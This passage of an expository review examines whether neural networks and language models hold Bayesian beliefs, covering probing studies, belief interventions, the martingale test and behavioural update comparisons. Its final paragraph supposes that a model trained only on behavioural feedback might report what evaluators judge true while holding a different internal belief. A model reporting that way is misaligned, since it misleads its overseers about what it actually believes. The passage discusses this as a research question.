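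The theory also predicts that attention to a letter n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. The trained networks matched this closely. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter's influence should change sign at every step. A single attention unit can't do this, because its weights are never negative. As expected, networks with one unit performed worse, and those with two used both to produce the alternating pattern.

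Nobody had built these predictions about the inside of the network into a probe, so they are better evidence than a good fit alone. But they also show that the network computes each belief afresh from the letters so far, whereas the counter turns one posterior into the next. The decoded beliefs can still agree with Bayes' rule at every step, as they do for someone who rereads the whole tally on the stone before answering.

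### Large language models reading an unfamiliar process

The networks described so far were trained on a single artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six open language models trained on ordinary text. The largest was Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed, so the model had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt.

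They fitted linear probes to 1,000 positions near the end of each sequence and tested them on 4,000 others. The best layers gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values. For two of the four families of processes, the activity also contained more information about the belief than the next prediction could supply. However, sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before also gave surprisingly high values in three families, so part of the high R² had a less interesting source.

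To change the beliefs, Balcells and colleagues fitted a second map, from beliefs to activity. Such a map gives little weight to directions in which activity hardly varies, so it avoids the main fault of the ordinary probe. When they inserted a new belief at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Changes in early layers were less effective, and later layers often seemed to restore the original prediction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) likewise found that changing late layers affected the output in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

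Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether changing a belief affects predictions beyond the next letter. The models also predicted less accurately than the decoded beliefs would allow. For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters.

Beliefs are harder to recover from a network trained on natural-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on text with an eight-state hidden variable. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the probe identified the current state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer.

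### The martingale test

Some tests need no access to a network's activity. If a belief follows Bayes' rule, its expected next value must equal its present value, a condition called the martingale property. Suppose the counter represents a probability of 0.75 that the coin favours heads. It then predicts heads with probability 0.625 and tails with probability 0.375. Heads would raise the belief to 0.9 and tails would lower it to 0.5, so the expected next value is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75. This average uses the system's own predictions, so the test does not require them to be correct, unlike the earlier test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty.

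In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the idea to six language models, including Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed most of the models 50 simulated coin flips and let them generate more. If a model treats the flips as coming from one coin of unknown bias, its average prediction should be the same for the next flip as for a much later one. Most models passed this test over 25 further flips, although GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

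Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. Their result supports a narrower claim, because the test assumes that the hidden variable is fixed and that the order of the data doesn't matter. An ideal observer of Shai and colleagues' process who has seen one A gives a probability of 0.67 that the next letter is A, but only about 0.35 that the letter twenty places later is A. That observer follows Bayes' rule exactly and would fail the test. An interpreter could therefore defend a language model by saying that the model expects the coin to change.

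The defence always works if the hidden variable is unrestricted. A language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and together these define a probability for every complete sequence. If we take the complete sequence as the hidden variable, each new symbol rules out the sequences that have a different symbol at that position, and the remaining probabilities change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This is the same kind of reading as the imaginary copy of a machine. The martingale test can rule something out only because Falck and colleagues fixed the type of model in advance.

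A system can also pass without learning anything, for example by always predicting heads with probability 0.5. So Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty about the coin shrank at the right rate as the models saw more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the right rate for Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

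Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently generated answers at the start largely removed the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The model also received no new evidence in this test, only its own answers.

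### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

Other behavioural tests compare a model's updates on evidence with those Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more consistently with the rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' updates and correct ones in games where players must infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy. The updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so. For beliefs decoded from inside the models, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in simple games, and by turn 3 in more complex ones such as a version of poker.

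Another approach is to look for predictable updates. If a model that leans towards an answer becomes more confident in it on average after reasoning, whatever the evidence, its beliefs violate the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this tendency, which it calls belief entrenchment, using the confidence that models express in their written output.

The confidence a model expresses may differ from whatever belief guides its predictions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee honest reports, even if the feedback is always correct. A system trained this way might learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. A behavioural test would then measure how consistent those answers are, and finding out whether the system holds a different belief would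 require evidence from its internal activity.
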